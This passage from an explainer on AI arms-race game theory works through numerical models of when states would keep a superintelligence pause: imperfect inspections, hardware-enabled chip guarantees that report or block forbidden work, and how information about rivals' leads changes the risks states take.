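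Imperfect inspections can therefore be enough. Suppose a government thinks there is a 40 percent chance that its rival is complying, and inspections would catch cheating half the time. If they find nothing, the chance that the rival is complying rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.3), or 57 percent, which is above the 50 percent threshold. Katzke and Futerman expect inspections to be feasible, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and states could keep these separate from their military computers. They concede that better algorithms or training spread over many sites could make inspections less feasible, but they consider political will a bigger obstacle than technology.

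But a trust dilemma can still require a lot of trust. If being left behind means conquest, *S* might be −18 instead of 0. With *T* = 8, the threshold would rise from 50 to 91 percent, and the same inspections would no longer be enough. *S* is this low because of the assumption that superintelligence is decisive. Katzke and Futerman could reply that a race would be nearly as bad as being left behind, which would lower both *R* and the threshold. Their conclusion that weak verification is enough depends on that reply being right.

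### Which agreements give a cheat the smallest head start

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, the secure processors that engineers could attach to AI chips, compare ways of designing an agreement. They give joint restraint a value of 1, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe a value of 0. Neither country gains by breaking the agreement first if

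*V* × (1 − *D*) × *F* < 1

where *V* is the value of winning, *D* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and *F* is the chance that the first country to cheat wins the race if no catastrophe happens. If *V* is 1.5 and *D* is 10 percent, the agreement is stable as long as *F* is below 74 percent. If *V* is 2, *F* has to be below 56 percent.

Fast detection keeps *F*, the cheating country's chance of winning, close to 50 percent, because the other country can start racing almost immediately. With *V* = 1.5 and *D* = 10 percent, a country that cheats with a 90 percent chance of winning has an expected payoff of 1.2, and the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. If quicker detection cuts that chance to 60 percent, the expected payoff falls to 0.81 and the situation becomes a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman treat the payoffs as fixed and verification as a source of confidence, but verification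 may also change the payoffs enough to make restraint the better choice.

One kind of agreement uses the processors only to report what the chips are doing. Either country can break it easily, but the other can then respond with all its chips. In the second kind, the chips themselves block forbidden work, and nobody can change the rules alone. However, a country that secretly found a way around the rules could race ahead while its rival's chips were still restricted. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable, since the first country to cheat would gain a smaller lead.

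They see an exception if a country could gain a decisive advantage within hours of breaking the rules. The other country would have no time to respond, so chips that block prohibited work would be the better protection. They did not find this scenario plausible in 2025. Agreements based on reporting could also collapse suddenly, because both countries would still own large numbers of unrestricted chips.

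A country that is well ahead may not want to join either kind of agreement. If it has an 80 percent chance of winning the race, *V* is 1.5 and *D* is 10 percent, racing is worth 1.08 to it and restraint is worth 1. The country behind would have to offer concessions worth at least 0.08. Aarne and Petrie also admit that states would probably prefer defeat by other people to destruction by AI. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of nothing, *F* would have to be below about 68 percent, rather than 74 percent, for an agreement to be stable.

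### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Monitoring shows each country how advanced the other is, which can affect how much risk they take if the agreement later collapses. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that can work faster by accepting a higher chance of disaster if they win and use the technology. A state that learns it is far ahead can be more careful, but if both learn that they are close, they take more risk to work faster.

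In the extreme case where the better-performing project always wins, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between the states, up to a maximum of 1 (complete safety). A lead of 1 equals the performance a state gives up by being completely safe, and an enmity of 1 means that losing to the rival is as bad as a disaster. With an enmity of 0.9, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.67 if its lead is 0.6 and 0.11 if its lead is 0.1.

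Openness is safer than secrecy when small leads matter less. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built long-range missiles quickly to catch up. In 1961 it discovered that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have prevented much of the buildup. But information can also speed up a race, as it did in 1957, when the Soviet Union publicly demonstrated its progress by launching Sputnik and the Americans accelerated their own satellite programme. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it.

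The model suggests a risk in monitoring a treaty, although it doesn't include one. If inspections show that two countries are almost level and small leads are decisive, a failed agreement could leave them in a more dangerous race than if they had never inspected each other. Inspectors could reduce this risk by reporting only whether each country was complying.

### The beliefs behind the disagreement

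The two views of the race differ mainly over how dangerous it is to advance alone. In Gan's example, the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if one country does so. If only that chance changes, advancing alone becomes worse than joint restraint once the chance passes 34 percent. At 40 percent, *T* is 2.2 and *S* is 0.4, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma, in which each country complies if it is at least 67 percent sure the other will. A 20 percent risk is not enough to produce this result in the example, although Katzke and Futerman write as though any non-negligible risk would be.

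Governments also disagree about what a lead is worth. A key issue, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), is whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage. The paper warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. People who expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, have less reason to fear a rival's head start. They would also expect more time to respond to cheating during a pause, since a rival that briefly moved ahead would not have won.

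Two governments could disagree about how risky the same technology is. If one puts the risk of advancing alone at 20 percent and the other puts it at 40 percent, only the first is tempted to cheat. The second would keep the pause if it trusted the first, but that trust is reasonable only if monitoring is strong enough to deter a government that thinks it could win safely.
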